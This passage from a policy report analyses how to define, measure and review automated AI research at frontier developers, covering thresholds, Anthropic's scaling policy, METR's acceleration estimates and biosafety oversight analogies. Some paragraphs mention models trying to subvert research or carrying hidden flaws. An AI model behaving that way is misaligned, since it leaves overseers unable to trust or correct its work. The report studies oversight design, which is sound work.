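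The student is the clearest example of a definition covering the wrong person. Suppose he asks a commercial agent to train a small model for a class assignment and hands in the result without reading the code. He has automated most of his AI research with a model that might be capable of much more. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the supplier would be the obvious offender. Whether the student would be one too depends on whether using a model over the internet counts as deploying it.

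A deployed model that keeps learning fits the phrase "self-improving" better than anything else in the table, but the phrase also covers a spam filter that adjusts itself whenever someone marks a message as junk. Such a filter may even modify its own functions, which is one of the precursor traits. The problem with a frontier model that keeps learning is that it changes after its safety tests, which new tests would address but a rule about research would not.

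The strict loop definition misses the most important case, the thousand agents, because someone chose the question in the evening and someone will decide in the morning what to keep. Almost all the automation that companies have disclosed so far looks like this, so a law that covered only closed loops would not have applied to it.

A combination works better than any of the five alone. A rule could cover a frontier developer's use of AI to plan, run or judge experiments that contribute to a more capable model, when the work continues to the next step before a person has examined the last one. This would include the agents and the grader but exclude the student and the programmer who gets suggested lines of code. It would also wrongly include an old-fashioned network search at a frontier developer, but that would add little burden if the only duty is to keep a record.

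### Does the category have an edge?

Nearly all modern software work uses AI somewhere, so a critic could say that "automated AI R&D" just means AI R&D. The history of computing supports this view. Engineers have long designed new chips with software that runs on older ones. Programmers often build a new version of a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, with the previous version. In both cases computers help to make better computers, and nobody has proposed requiring a permit for the work. If coding agents are one more step of the same kind, any boundary around automated AI R&D is arbitrary. Companies will arrange their work to fall outside it. Officials who are afraid of missing something will widen it, as NIH did when it put ordinary tuberculosis studies on its list.

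She is right about the middle of the range. There are many ways of working between a suggested line of code and a thousand unsupervised agents, and no clear point at which research becomes automated. But the compiler example misses a difference between the two ends. Compilers don't use the result of one experiment to choose the next. When agents do that many times before anyone looks, they have taken over a part of research that earlier tools left to people. A definition focused on this part still has doubtful cases, but it no longer covers the whole software industry.

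A drafter can also avoid most of the problem by first defining which companies the law covers. Ball points out that two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, cover catastrophic risks "resulting from internal use" of a large developer's frontier models. That can include automated research without anyone having to define it. A House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would likewise require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Because there are so few of these companies, the law could apply to all of their AI research. Officials would then ask how much of the work AI does, and would not need to rule on whether a given project is "automated".

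Covering only frontier developers excludes the student and most of the world's programmers, and is probably the best reply to the objection. But somebody has to decide who counts as a frontier developer. Under Moran's bill the Commerce Secretary decides, and the Whitesides bill lets the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology determine which systems are at the frontier. Chip designers and contractors would not be covered, so a developer might move some of its research to a partner. The Whitesides bill has a larger gap, because it affects only developers that sign a testing agreement, and a company that would rather not answer could decline to sign.

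The other good reply is to impose stricter duties as the danger grows. Rep. Pat Harrigan's office, in *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026), presents the monitoring bill as a way to follow developments without new mandates. The bill's wording is very broad, but this does little harm because the companies it covers only have to answer questions. The Sanders–Casar bill's wording may be just as broad, but it imposes a ban. As a middle course, IFP suggests identifying the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and encouraging companies that cross one to move people and computing power elsewhere. It adds that concrete thresholds might help people who disagree about the future to compromise. For example, someone who expects automation to stall can accept a rule that would never take effect if she is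 right.

Grading the duties creates a threshold at every step, and a company will still have a reason to stay just below the level at which review begins. The 2026 policy on life-science research is also graded, and biologists can't tell where review ends and the ban begins because nobody defined "substantial risk". But grading makes errors less harmful. If an official misjudges a doubtful case, a company keeps some unnecessary records or undergoes a review it could have skipped. Under a single rule backed by a ban, the same misjudgement could stop the project or leave it with no oversight.

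### Should safety research be exempt?

If automated research makes AI more capable and more dangerous, it seems perverse to slow down safety research. A rule would do harm if it delayed the next project like Anthropic's supervision experiment while capability research continued elsewhere. IFP's version of pacing goes further and would have companies shift resources towards safety research when they cross a threshold. An exemption for safety research is therefore attractive, and companies would certainly ask for one.

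Exempting safety research would be difficult because safety and capability researchers use the same methods. Both give agents a measurable goal, let them train models on a cluster, and keep what works. Results from one field can also be useful in the other. The supervision experiment tested how to get good performance from a strong model with a weak supervisor, which a company also needs to do to train a model on problems its staff can't solve. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and then helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. When Anthropic estimated how it divided its research computing, it had to make a rule for work that served both purposes equally. An exemption would give every team with such a project a reason to describe it as safety work, and the description might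 well be honest.

The exemption for safety research would be hard to justify even if everyone labelled their work correctly. A main fear about automated research is that people will no longer understand it, and agents can produce incomprehensible safety research as quickly as any other kind. Mistakes in safety research may also do more harm, because developers could rely on the results to supervise later models. A model's work on detecting hidden flaws especially needs review, because the model may have such a flaw itself.

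The texts differ on whether they cover safety research, mostly by accident. CSET's definition covers work that improves "capabilities", so it would exclude a safety project that didn't improve them, though the workshop wasn't trying to write an exemption. Moran's list includes "evaluation", which is a large part of safety research, and the bill makes no exception for safety work. Covering safety research seems right, since the duty is only to report. A safety team can file a report without delaying its experiments much, and the government would want to know that a model could do this work alone.

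For heavier duties, a drafter could base the exemption on what happens to the results. Agents could run safety experiments under light rules as long as the models, code and data stayed out of the company's main training runs. Ordinary review would begin when someone wanted to use them there. Under this rule, Anthropic's agents could have finished their supervision project without waiting for anyone, and a reviewer would have examined their method before it affected a product. Tests that leave a model unchanged, such as checks for deception, could face even lighter rules. In biology, the 2017 framework instead excluded work for surveillance and vaccine production, and by 2023 the NSABB wanted to end those blanket exclusions.

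Some of the work that IFP wants to encourage, such as making society more resilient to cyberattacks or engineered viruses, needs no exemption. An agent that repairs a hospital's software isn't improving an AI system, so a definition of automated AI R&D wouldn't cover its work.

A rule about results would not fully stop ideas from spreading. Reviewers can keep a file out of a training run, but a researcher who knows what the safety team's agents discovered may still use the idea in her own work. This is a reason to keep records of exempt projects too, so that someone can later trace where an idea came from.

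## Choosing a threshold and measuring it

Graded duties need thresholds that determine when each duty begins. The 2026 life-science policy did not define its main threshold, "substantial risk". A regulator of AI research could set numerical thresholds instead, because companies already record their agents' actions, costs and scores. But each of these measures can change for reasons that have little to do with danger.

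*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and lists the weaknesses of each. Some track how far AI has taken over the research, others whether AI is improving faster, and others whether people can still oversee the work. For this last group, the paper defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. A company whose staff check the work well can automate a great deal and keep this gap small, so the amount of automation alone is a poor guide to the risk.

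### Benchmarks and task length

The easiest measure to obtain is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with scores. Companies already publish results on benchmarks such as software repair and machine-learning contests. Anthropic reports that AI systems' success on one test of reproducing research results rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Once scores reach the maximum, a test can't measure further improvement. According to a METR researcher's posts, shared by the forum user wunan, scores on all of Anthropic's own tests of AI research ability were close to the maximum by November 2025. Such a test could show that a model had passed a threshold, but not by how much.

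Scores can also overstate ability, because some tasks come from public websites and end up in the training data, and because real research has vaguer goals and slower feedback than a test. Chan and colleagues conclude that a rising score shows that automation is getting closer but might not show how far away it is.

The result also depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Mythos Preview made the training code in Anthropic's speed test 52 times faster. METR used a harder test, the NanoGPT speedrun, which is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already found most of the improvements, reaching a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps. METR gave six models the record-holding code of March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to spend, and The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. METR roughly estimates that a person needs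 16 hours for each further 1% improvement. Most of a company's own code probably falls between these two cases.

METR's better-known measure is the length of task a model can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length depends heavily on how often the model has to succeed. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it was about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%. A law about models that can do "a day's work" would have to specify a success rate.

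By April, METR was running out of long tasks. It found that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure. If the length of time models can work doubles every four months, as Anthropic believes, a 40-hour model would have followed by about September, and a regulator with a 40-hour threshold might have had no way to confirm that the model had reached it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) adds that the tasks behind this measure leave out much of what makes research hard, such as coordinating five projects in a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.

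### Where the time and money go

Benchmarks measure what a model could do for a company. To find out what it does there, Chan and colleagues suggest using software that records how researchers spend their time. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing agents and checking the results would be strong evidence of automation. However, the software can't record what a researcher thinks about on the way home, or whether an hour of review involved careful reading.

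OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures something similar from the agents' side. It counts hours, not results, so ten agents stuck on the same bug add as much to it as ten making discoveries. OpenAI also publishes how often people have to intervene in agents' tasks. Bodkin and colleagues consider this the published figure that comes closest to measuring understanding, but point out that a researcher may intervene just because the output failed, without understanding the code.

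Spending is easier to measure. Chan and colleagues propose dividing a company's computing costs for research by its total research spending, since this share should rise as machines replace staff. Suppose a company spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else, a share of 80%. If it then adds a $5 billion training run, the share rises to 90%, even though machines haven't replaced any staff. Separating the cost of running research agents from the cost of training models or serving customers helps, but companies regard that breakdown as highly sensitive.

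Counting researchers could mislead in the other direction. A company may hire more people as automation advances, because the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of the rest of the work and so become more valuable.

### Epoch AI's scale

Anthropic claims that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development. The word "leads" comes from a scale that Epoch AI published in June 2026. Epoch AI divided the work of a frontier developer into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each.

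| Rating | Name | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close human direction |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
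| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

This is more informative than a percentage of code, because a regulator could see, for example, that AI leads in monitoring training runs but only assists in choosing them. However, Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". The difference between a 3 and a 4 is roughly the difference between directing closely and supervising, and two managers could rate the same work differently. Such differences in judgment can't explain a rise from 1% to 26% in five months, but they might explain a rise from 26% to 30%, which matters if a duty begins at 30%.

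The share of tasks automated also depends on how finely the work is divided. If Epoch AI split one automated task into four, the share would rise. A simple count also gives writing a summary the same weight as deciding what to scale up. Future AI research may not resemble human research, either. Epoch AI notes that agents may never need to write each other memos, so a list of human tasks could miss the real change.

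### Progress per unit of compute

Another approach is to measure results, regardless of who does the work. If a company needs half as much computing this year as last year to reach the same score, its efficiency has doubled. This measure should reflect better methods whether people or agents found them, but it can't separate the agents' contribution from the people's.

It also has less obvious problems. Reaching a score of 50% might take less computing power every year while the best possible score stays at 75%. The gain from a new method can also depend on the scale at which it is tested. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design when both used little computing power, and 26 times as efficient when they used thirty times as much.

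A capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows whether the best models are improving faster, but the measured speedup depends on when the analyst decides the faster period began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview found growth had sped up 1.86 times if the faster period began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6. The cause of a speedup can also be unclear. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four metrics but attributed it to reasoning models, so a threshold based on speed alone would have given a false warning about automated research.

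### Asking the staff

A company can survey its researchers in an afternoon, and their estimates have been rising. In November 2025, heavy users of Claude at Anthropic gave a median estimate of a twofold gain. In March 2026, the median from a different group was fourfold. By the autumn, informal reports from staff had reached about twelvefold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* was much lower, at a speed-up of around 1.6 times in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026, shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

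METR has examined such surveys closely and puts little trust in them. In May 2026 it concluded that Anthropic's survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It is also unclear what people are estimating. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, it asked how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked, and the two can differ. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in minutes instead of the many hours it would have taken by hand. But without AI she might never have built it, so the hours saved may overstate the value she gained.

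A controlled trial that allows AI for some tasks and not for others ought to settle this, but METR reported in February 2026 that its latest one had become unreliable because more and more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those developers probably gained the most from AI, so the trial would underestimate its benefit.

The amount of merged code gives a rough check on the surveys. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code would imply if each line were as good and as concise as before. Under every economic model he tried, researchers were producing more than twice as much. Some of his colleagues disagree, and constant code quality is a large assumption.

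### What 90% automation could mean

Suppose a company announces that AI now does 90% of its research work, ten times as fast as people did. By Amdahl's law, the formula from the start of this report, the company's research as a whole should be 1 / ((1 − 0.9) + 0.9/10) = 1/0.19, or about 5.3 times as fast.

That assumes a person or an AI is always working, but researchers also wait for experiments to finish. Suppose waiting used to take 40% of calendar time and AI doesn't shorten it. The other 60% shrinks to 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.114 of the original time. Adding back the wait gives 0.514, so the overall speed-up is only about 1.9.

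All four of these companies could truthfully report 90%:

| How much faster AI does its 90% | Time originally spent waiting | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | None | 1.8 |
| 10 times | 40% | 1.9 |
| 10 times | None | 5.3 |
| 100 times | None | 9.2 |

The slower companies aren't necessarily safer. If nobody at the second company reads what its agents write, while staff at the third carefully check what theirs write, the second has the larger oversight gap.

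Automating the last few per cent of the work can speed up research more than automating the first 90%. In the bottom row, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% would increase the speed-up from about 9 to about 50. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the final bottleneck could transform the pace of research while barely changing the metrics.

Model progress also doesn't speed up in proportion to researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that research labour would have to speed up roughly ten times to double overall progress. In Cotra's reasoning, models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, so doubling progress through better methods alone means finding those methods two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor,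 or four to nine times, and the estimate rises to ten because the easy ideas then run out sooner. Redwood Research guesses five times, and understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eight. A regulator who wanted to act when progress doubled, but could only measure staff productivity, would not know which of these numbers to use as the threshold.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have voluntary safety frameworks with a threshold for automated research. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It can also cross through "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions. First, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities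 improve twice as fast as it would otherwise expect and at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Second, it must be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even more acceleration.

"Double" here means two years of normal progress in one year. If the effective scale of models, which counts both computing and better methods, normally grows ninefold each year, it would grow 81-fold in a year of doubled progress.

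Anthropic arrived at this wording in stages. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research into two (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.0, published in February 2026, referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate of progress itself. Anthropic clarified the wording in version 3.1 in April, and said the substance had not changed much. By Cotra's and Redwood's estimates, researchers would have to work five or ten times as fast to double progress, so the second reading sets a much higher threshold.

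The consequences of reaching the threshold have changed more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, on the grounds that if one careful company stops, the least careful ones set the pace. At the research threshold, Anthropic now plans ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It recommends that every frontier developer also make a strong argument that state-backed thieves, the company's own staff (including the CEO), and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't promise to meet that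 standard alone.

A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". The framework's April 2025 version called for stronger security at this level and a halt to development only at a higher "Critical" level. Google DeepMind's framework recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Chan and colleagues quoted both companies' thresholds in March 2026 without reporting that either had been met, and the companies may have revised them since. OpenAI's wording is hard to apply to the automated "research intern" the company believes it now has, because an intern is less skilled than a mid-career engineer but a researcher can run a dozen of them at once.

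### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below the threshold of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. These estimates fall below the threshold by far less than the error in any of the measurements.

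METR's November estimate that the pace had roughly doubled comes from the most thorough outside attempt so far to measure the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute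 was not the explanation.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers go faster.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concludes that Anthropic has already met the threshold. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it. I think Cotra's argument is stronger, because the policy requires only that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling and that automation be a plausible cause. The baseline also supports her conclusion, since METR compared the past year with the unusually fast period after reasoning models arrived, which makes a doubling harder to show. Anthropic could reply that METR measured well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to capabilities overall.

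METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

### How companies could game the numbers

Companies collect almost all of these figures themselves. Chan and colleagues worry that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. Researchers might also play down AI's part in an important decision to protect their own reputations. At other times a company would want to exaggerate, because investors and recruits like to hear that its models are doing the research, and some of the same numbers appear in its marketing.

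A developer could report a result below the threshold without lying. If a person approves the result at the end, a task moves from "autonomous" to "leads". A different starting date can halve the measured acceleration, and a test run with poor software tools will make a model look weak. Anthropic's "less than two" was defensible, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Measures of harm create a worse incentive. Chan and colleagues would count the flaws people later discover in AI-written work and the incidents in which models try to subvert the research. These are among the most useful of the 14 metrics because they concern oversight directly. But a company that looks harder will find more, so a limit on the number of reported incidents would penalise the companies that search most thoroughly. It would be better to require companies to search in a standard way and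 to set no limit on what they find. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests and run the staff surveys, but most of the other figures need an audit.

### Do red lines track the risk?

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier developers, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. According to the study's summary, 20 of them saw the automation of AI research as among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin and colleagues took a lower figure, 14, from one of the study's charts. The interviewers also asked about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if anyone crosses them. The interviewees were split on the idea, and even its supporters saw problems.

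A forecaster at a nonprofit described the most fundamental problem: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that worries people. Everyone can agree that a system which improves itself beyond human control is dangerous, but nobody can measure that. A coding test gives a measurable threshold, but a model could pass the test and change little. In 2026, for example, Anthropic made its threshold more precise, and its models then plausibly crossed it while METR considered the catastrophic risk low.

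Other participants doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or feared that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. They also worried that a red line could come too early and block useful work, or come too late to help. One researcher at a frontier developer expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach it without much happening. A crude rule is at least hard to argue with, and a former frontier researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

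Many of the sceptics preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on automation and more information about the models companies use internally. Support for transparency was nearly unanimous.

Only 25 of the 182 people invited to join the study took part, the sample wasn't random, and one author did the main coding of the interviews. The participants were also speaking before most of the automation in this report had happened. They were discussing models that could handle tasks of an hour or two, and some of them may since have changed their minds. The forecaster's point doesn't depend on when it was made, though.

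### Several weak indicators, and a review

If every precise measure tracks the risk less well over time, a regulator can use several that err in different directions, as Chan and colleagues recommend. They would be particularly concerned if AI played a larger role in high-stakes decisions while flaws in its work became more common. Either change alone might be harmless. A regulator could also track the rate of progress on a capability index and the list of actions that agents may take without approval, such as starting a large training run.

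Acting when any one of several indicators is triggered reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms. Suppose each of three indicators misses 30% of dangerous situations and raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only 2.7% of dangerous situations (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), but at least one will raise a false alarm in about 27% of harmless ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

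A false alarm rate of 27% would be intolerable for a ban but may be acceptable for a review, which takes some weeks of experts' time and a company's cooperation. This is the main reason to attach early thresholds to reviews and to demand much stronger evidence before stopping any work. For the mid-July models, a ban at Anthropic's threshold might have halted work that METR judged to carry little catastrophic risk, whereas a review would have had outsiders examine the private data and give an opinion, much as METR did.

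Bodkin and colleagues object that metrics like these have no defined value at which the risk becomes excessive, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed limits for the figures it publishes. They would instead test whether staff understand the work. The objection is serious if the metric triggers a ban, but a trigger for review can be rough because reviewers will examine what the metric leaves out. Anthropic's policy suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter consequences.

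The arithmetic above assumes that the three indicators err independently, which makes it too optimistic if one company supplies them all. Whatever leads the company to understate one may lead it to understate the others. At least one indicator should come from another source, such as benchmarks that outsiders run or estimates of computing from public records. Companies might also learn to treat reviews as a formality if nothing ever followed from them, so the reviewers would need some power to require changes.

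A regulator will also need to frequently revise whatever numbers it chooses, because Claude quickly went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it.

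## Deciding who reviews the work, and when

A threshold that triggers a review does little good unless a competent reviewer is ready to start. In American life-science research, scientists review their own work first, followed by their institution's committee and the funding agency. It is hard to know how well these reviewers do because the risky projects they miss are hard to count.

### How often risky work reaches a reviewer

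In the five years to early 2023, NIH referred only three projects to the HHS group that reviewed research under the 2017 framework, P3CO. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined HHS's policies, interviewed officials and compared the framework with GAO's criteria for effective oversight. Its January 2023 report, *Public Health Preparedness*, found that HHS had no standard for deciding when research was "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced pathogen. Such research may be rare, but funding staff had to use their own judgement, so they could also miss projects that needed the special review.

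P3CO relied on the funding agency to spot risky proposals. In 2023 the NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, recommended giving researchers and their institutions a defined role in spotting them too.

Laboratories in the select agent programme made the opposite error. About four in five of their requests for special permission were unnecessary. Laboratories seem to ask when in doubt if the rules name the experiments that need permission and breaking the rules is a serious offence. However, a count of requests leaves out the laboratories that should have asked and didn't.

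Institutions have also kept quiet about incidents they clearly had to report. In 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a listed bacterium, and the university did not tell the government. Officials found out the following year, after an activist group, the Sunshine Project, asked for the university's records. This accident had already happened, which made it much easier to recognise than an experiment that might turn out badly.

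### Would two committees reach the same decision?

Nobody appears to have given the same DURC proposal to many universities' committees and compared their decisions. The closest evidence comes from the ethics committees that review research on people. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green and colleagues, 2006) describes a low-risk study that needed approval at 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. The researchers had designed the study to qualify for a quick review, but only ten sites gave it one. Another 31 required a full review, one exempted the study and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Most of the requests for revision concerned the wording of consent forms.

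Ethics committees disagreed this much about a harmless study despite having detailed federal regulations and decades of practice. Committees applying the 2026 life-science policy have to interpret "substantial risk" without a definition, so they are unlikely to agree more often. Even within NIH, staff and their principal deputy director produced different lists of projects to suspend in 2025.

### The Boston University dispute

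In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a paper about a chimeric coronavirus. They had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original 2020 strain to find out whether the spike explained why Omicron caused milder disease. In mice bred to be vulnerable to the virus, ordinary Omicron killed none, the chimera killed 80%, and the original strain killed all.

The argument that followed was partly about whether the team had made a virus more dangerous. The chimera was more dangerous than Omicron but, as the university pointed out, less dangerous than the original strain. The rules did not specify which comparison to use.

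The other argument was about whether the university should have told NIH about the experiment. An official at NIH's infectious-disease institute told reporters that the team had not mentioned it in its grant applications or progress reports, and that the institute would have wanted to discuss it first. The university answered that it had no duty to tell NIH. Its own biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work, and the university had paid for the experiment itself. NIH grants had supported only tools and equipment that the team also used elsewhere.

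Two reviewers examined the experiment before it began, and a third, with a plausible interest in it, learned about it from the press. The university's position was reasonable under rules that depended on who funded the work. The 2026 policy partly closes this gap by requiring universities with federal life-science funding to evaluate their other life-science projects too. AI companies could have the same dispute over shared resources. If a safety team and a product team use the same agents and training code, each can honestly say that a given experiment was the other's responsibility.

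### The conflict of interest

A university committee reviews the work of colleagues who bring in grants, and part of each grant pays the university's overheads. Refusing a project costs the university money and may end a committee member's friendship with a colleague. A funding agency that declares a project dangerous may have to explain why it supported the earlier stages. In 2017 GAO criticised the select agent programme on similar grounds, because the two departments that ran it also owned laboratories that it oversaw.

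But the people with the conflict of interest usually know the most about the work. An outsider needs weeks to learn what a colleague at the same institution already understands, including which safeguards the laboratory actually uses. The government gave institutions a role in 2014 for this reason.

The 2026 policy adds the ITPRB, a board separate from the university, but the funding agencies set it up and make the final decision. A project with a wrong negative attestation also never reaches the board unless the university or the agency notices the error, so the board's independence mostly helps with cases that less independent people have chosen to send it.

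NIH's draft biosafety policy of August 2026 relies more on public disclosure. It covers institutional biosafety committees, which approve how laboratories handle engineered organisms and, if the draft takes effect, would do the same for other biohazards. According to a table of changes from NIH (2026), each institution would have to give a written assurance that it complies, which NIH would approve for four years at a time. The institution would also keep a current list of committee members on its website and post every incident report there, including minor ones it doesn't have to send to NIH. At present, people have to file freedom of information requests to see the reports that NIH holds.

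The draft also focuses NIH's review on the most dangerous organisms. Today NIH must approve any reduction in a project's containment level. Under the draft, it would approve only first requests involving microbes in the two highest of four risk groups, and committees would handle the others. The draft would also let a single committee member approve listed types of low-risk work, such as experiments on well-understood cell lines. The current rules forbid approval by one member. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) shows that the policy would apply to projects NIH doesn't fund, as long as the institution receives some NIH money. The policy would therefore have covered Boston University's experiment, even though the university paid for it.

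These measures let outsiders see who sits on the committees and what has gone wrong, which may be enough to embarrass a careless institution. They don't make the committees more independent, and they could tempt a laboratory to describe an accident as too trivial to report.

### Four possible reviewers for an AI company

GAO judges oversight bodies partly by their independence, their expertise and their ability to carry out reviews. No candidate for reviewing automated AI R&D does well on every criterion.

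| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Expertise | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal committee | Low | Complete, if managers cooperate | High | Can grow with the company |
| Board or trust | Moderate | Mostly what managers report | Varies | A few part-time members |
| Embedded outside reviewers | Depends on who picks and pays them | High | High | Few qualified people |
| Government body | High from the company, lower from politicians | Depends on law or agreement | Varies | Depends on its budget |

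An **internal committee** is the AI equivalent of the university's review entity, but with a stronger conflict of interest. A university earns overheads from a risky project, while an AI company may depend on one for its next product. Many committee members would also own shares in the company. They could still do useful work because they can read everything and ask the engineers directly.

A **board or trust** can overrule the chief executive, at least formally. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can delay a release. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board and whose members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. These bodies are better suited to deciding whether the company should accept a risk than to discovering it, because a director who meets managers every few weeks can't know what thousands of agents did in between.

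The White House has so far favoured this kind of internal oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement from September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and points out that the company whose chief executive is calling for a slowdown is winning the race. His objection applies even if the chief executive is sincere, because sincere people can still be wrong about their own companies.

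**Embedded outside reviewers** would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The reviewers are to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with some reviewers by November. Bodkin and colleagues mention a similar commitment from OpenAI.

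Amodei compares the arrangement with banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. AI reviewers are in a somewhat weaker position, because the company that invited them can decline to invite them again, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Bodkin and colleagues doubt that reviewers who depend on voluntary access will feel free to report failures, especially with so few frontier developers to work for. Even after Anthropic gave METR access, it redacted most of METR's best evidence.

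The law could fix some of this by requiring access and taking the choice of reviewer away from the company. Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal by Hadfield and Clark in which governments license private regulators and require developers to use them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests using several outside assessors and averaging their estimates of each company's risk, with the same weights for every company. A company would then gain less by winning over one assessor. Neither proposal would create more experts, and many of the people who understand frontier training already work for the developers.

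A **government body** has the best claim to act for the public, but its political superiors may care more about beating a foreign rival than about a slow review. AI Futures Project worries that officials could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company they dislike, which is harder to do with a numerical limit that applies to everyone.

### Can CAISI do it?

The obvious candidate to review the work is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its access to models has been improving. In May 2026 the department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* adds that evaluators may receive models with their safeguards weakened or removed, so they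 can see what the models can do. But this is still pre-release testing, which comes too late if a model has already been doing research by then.

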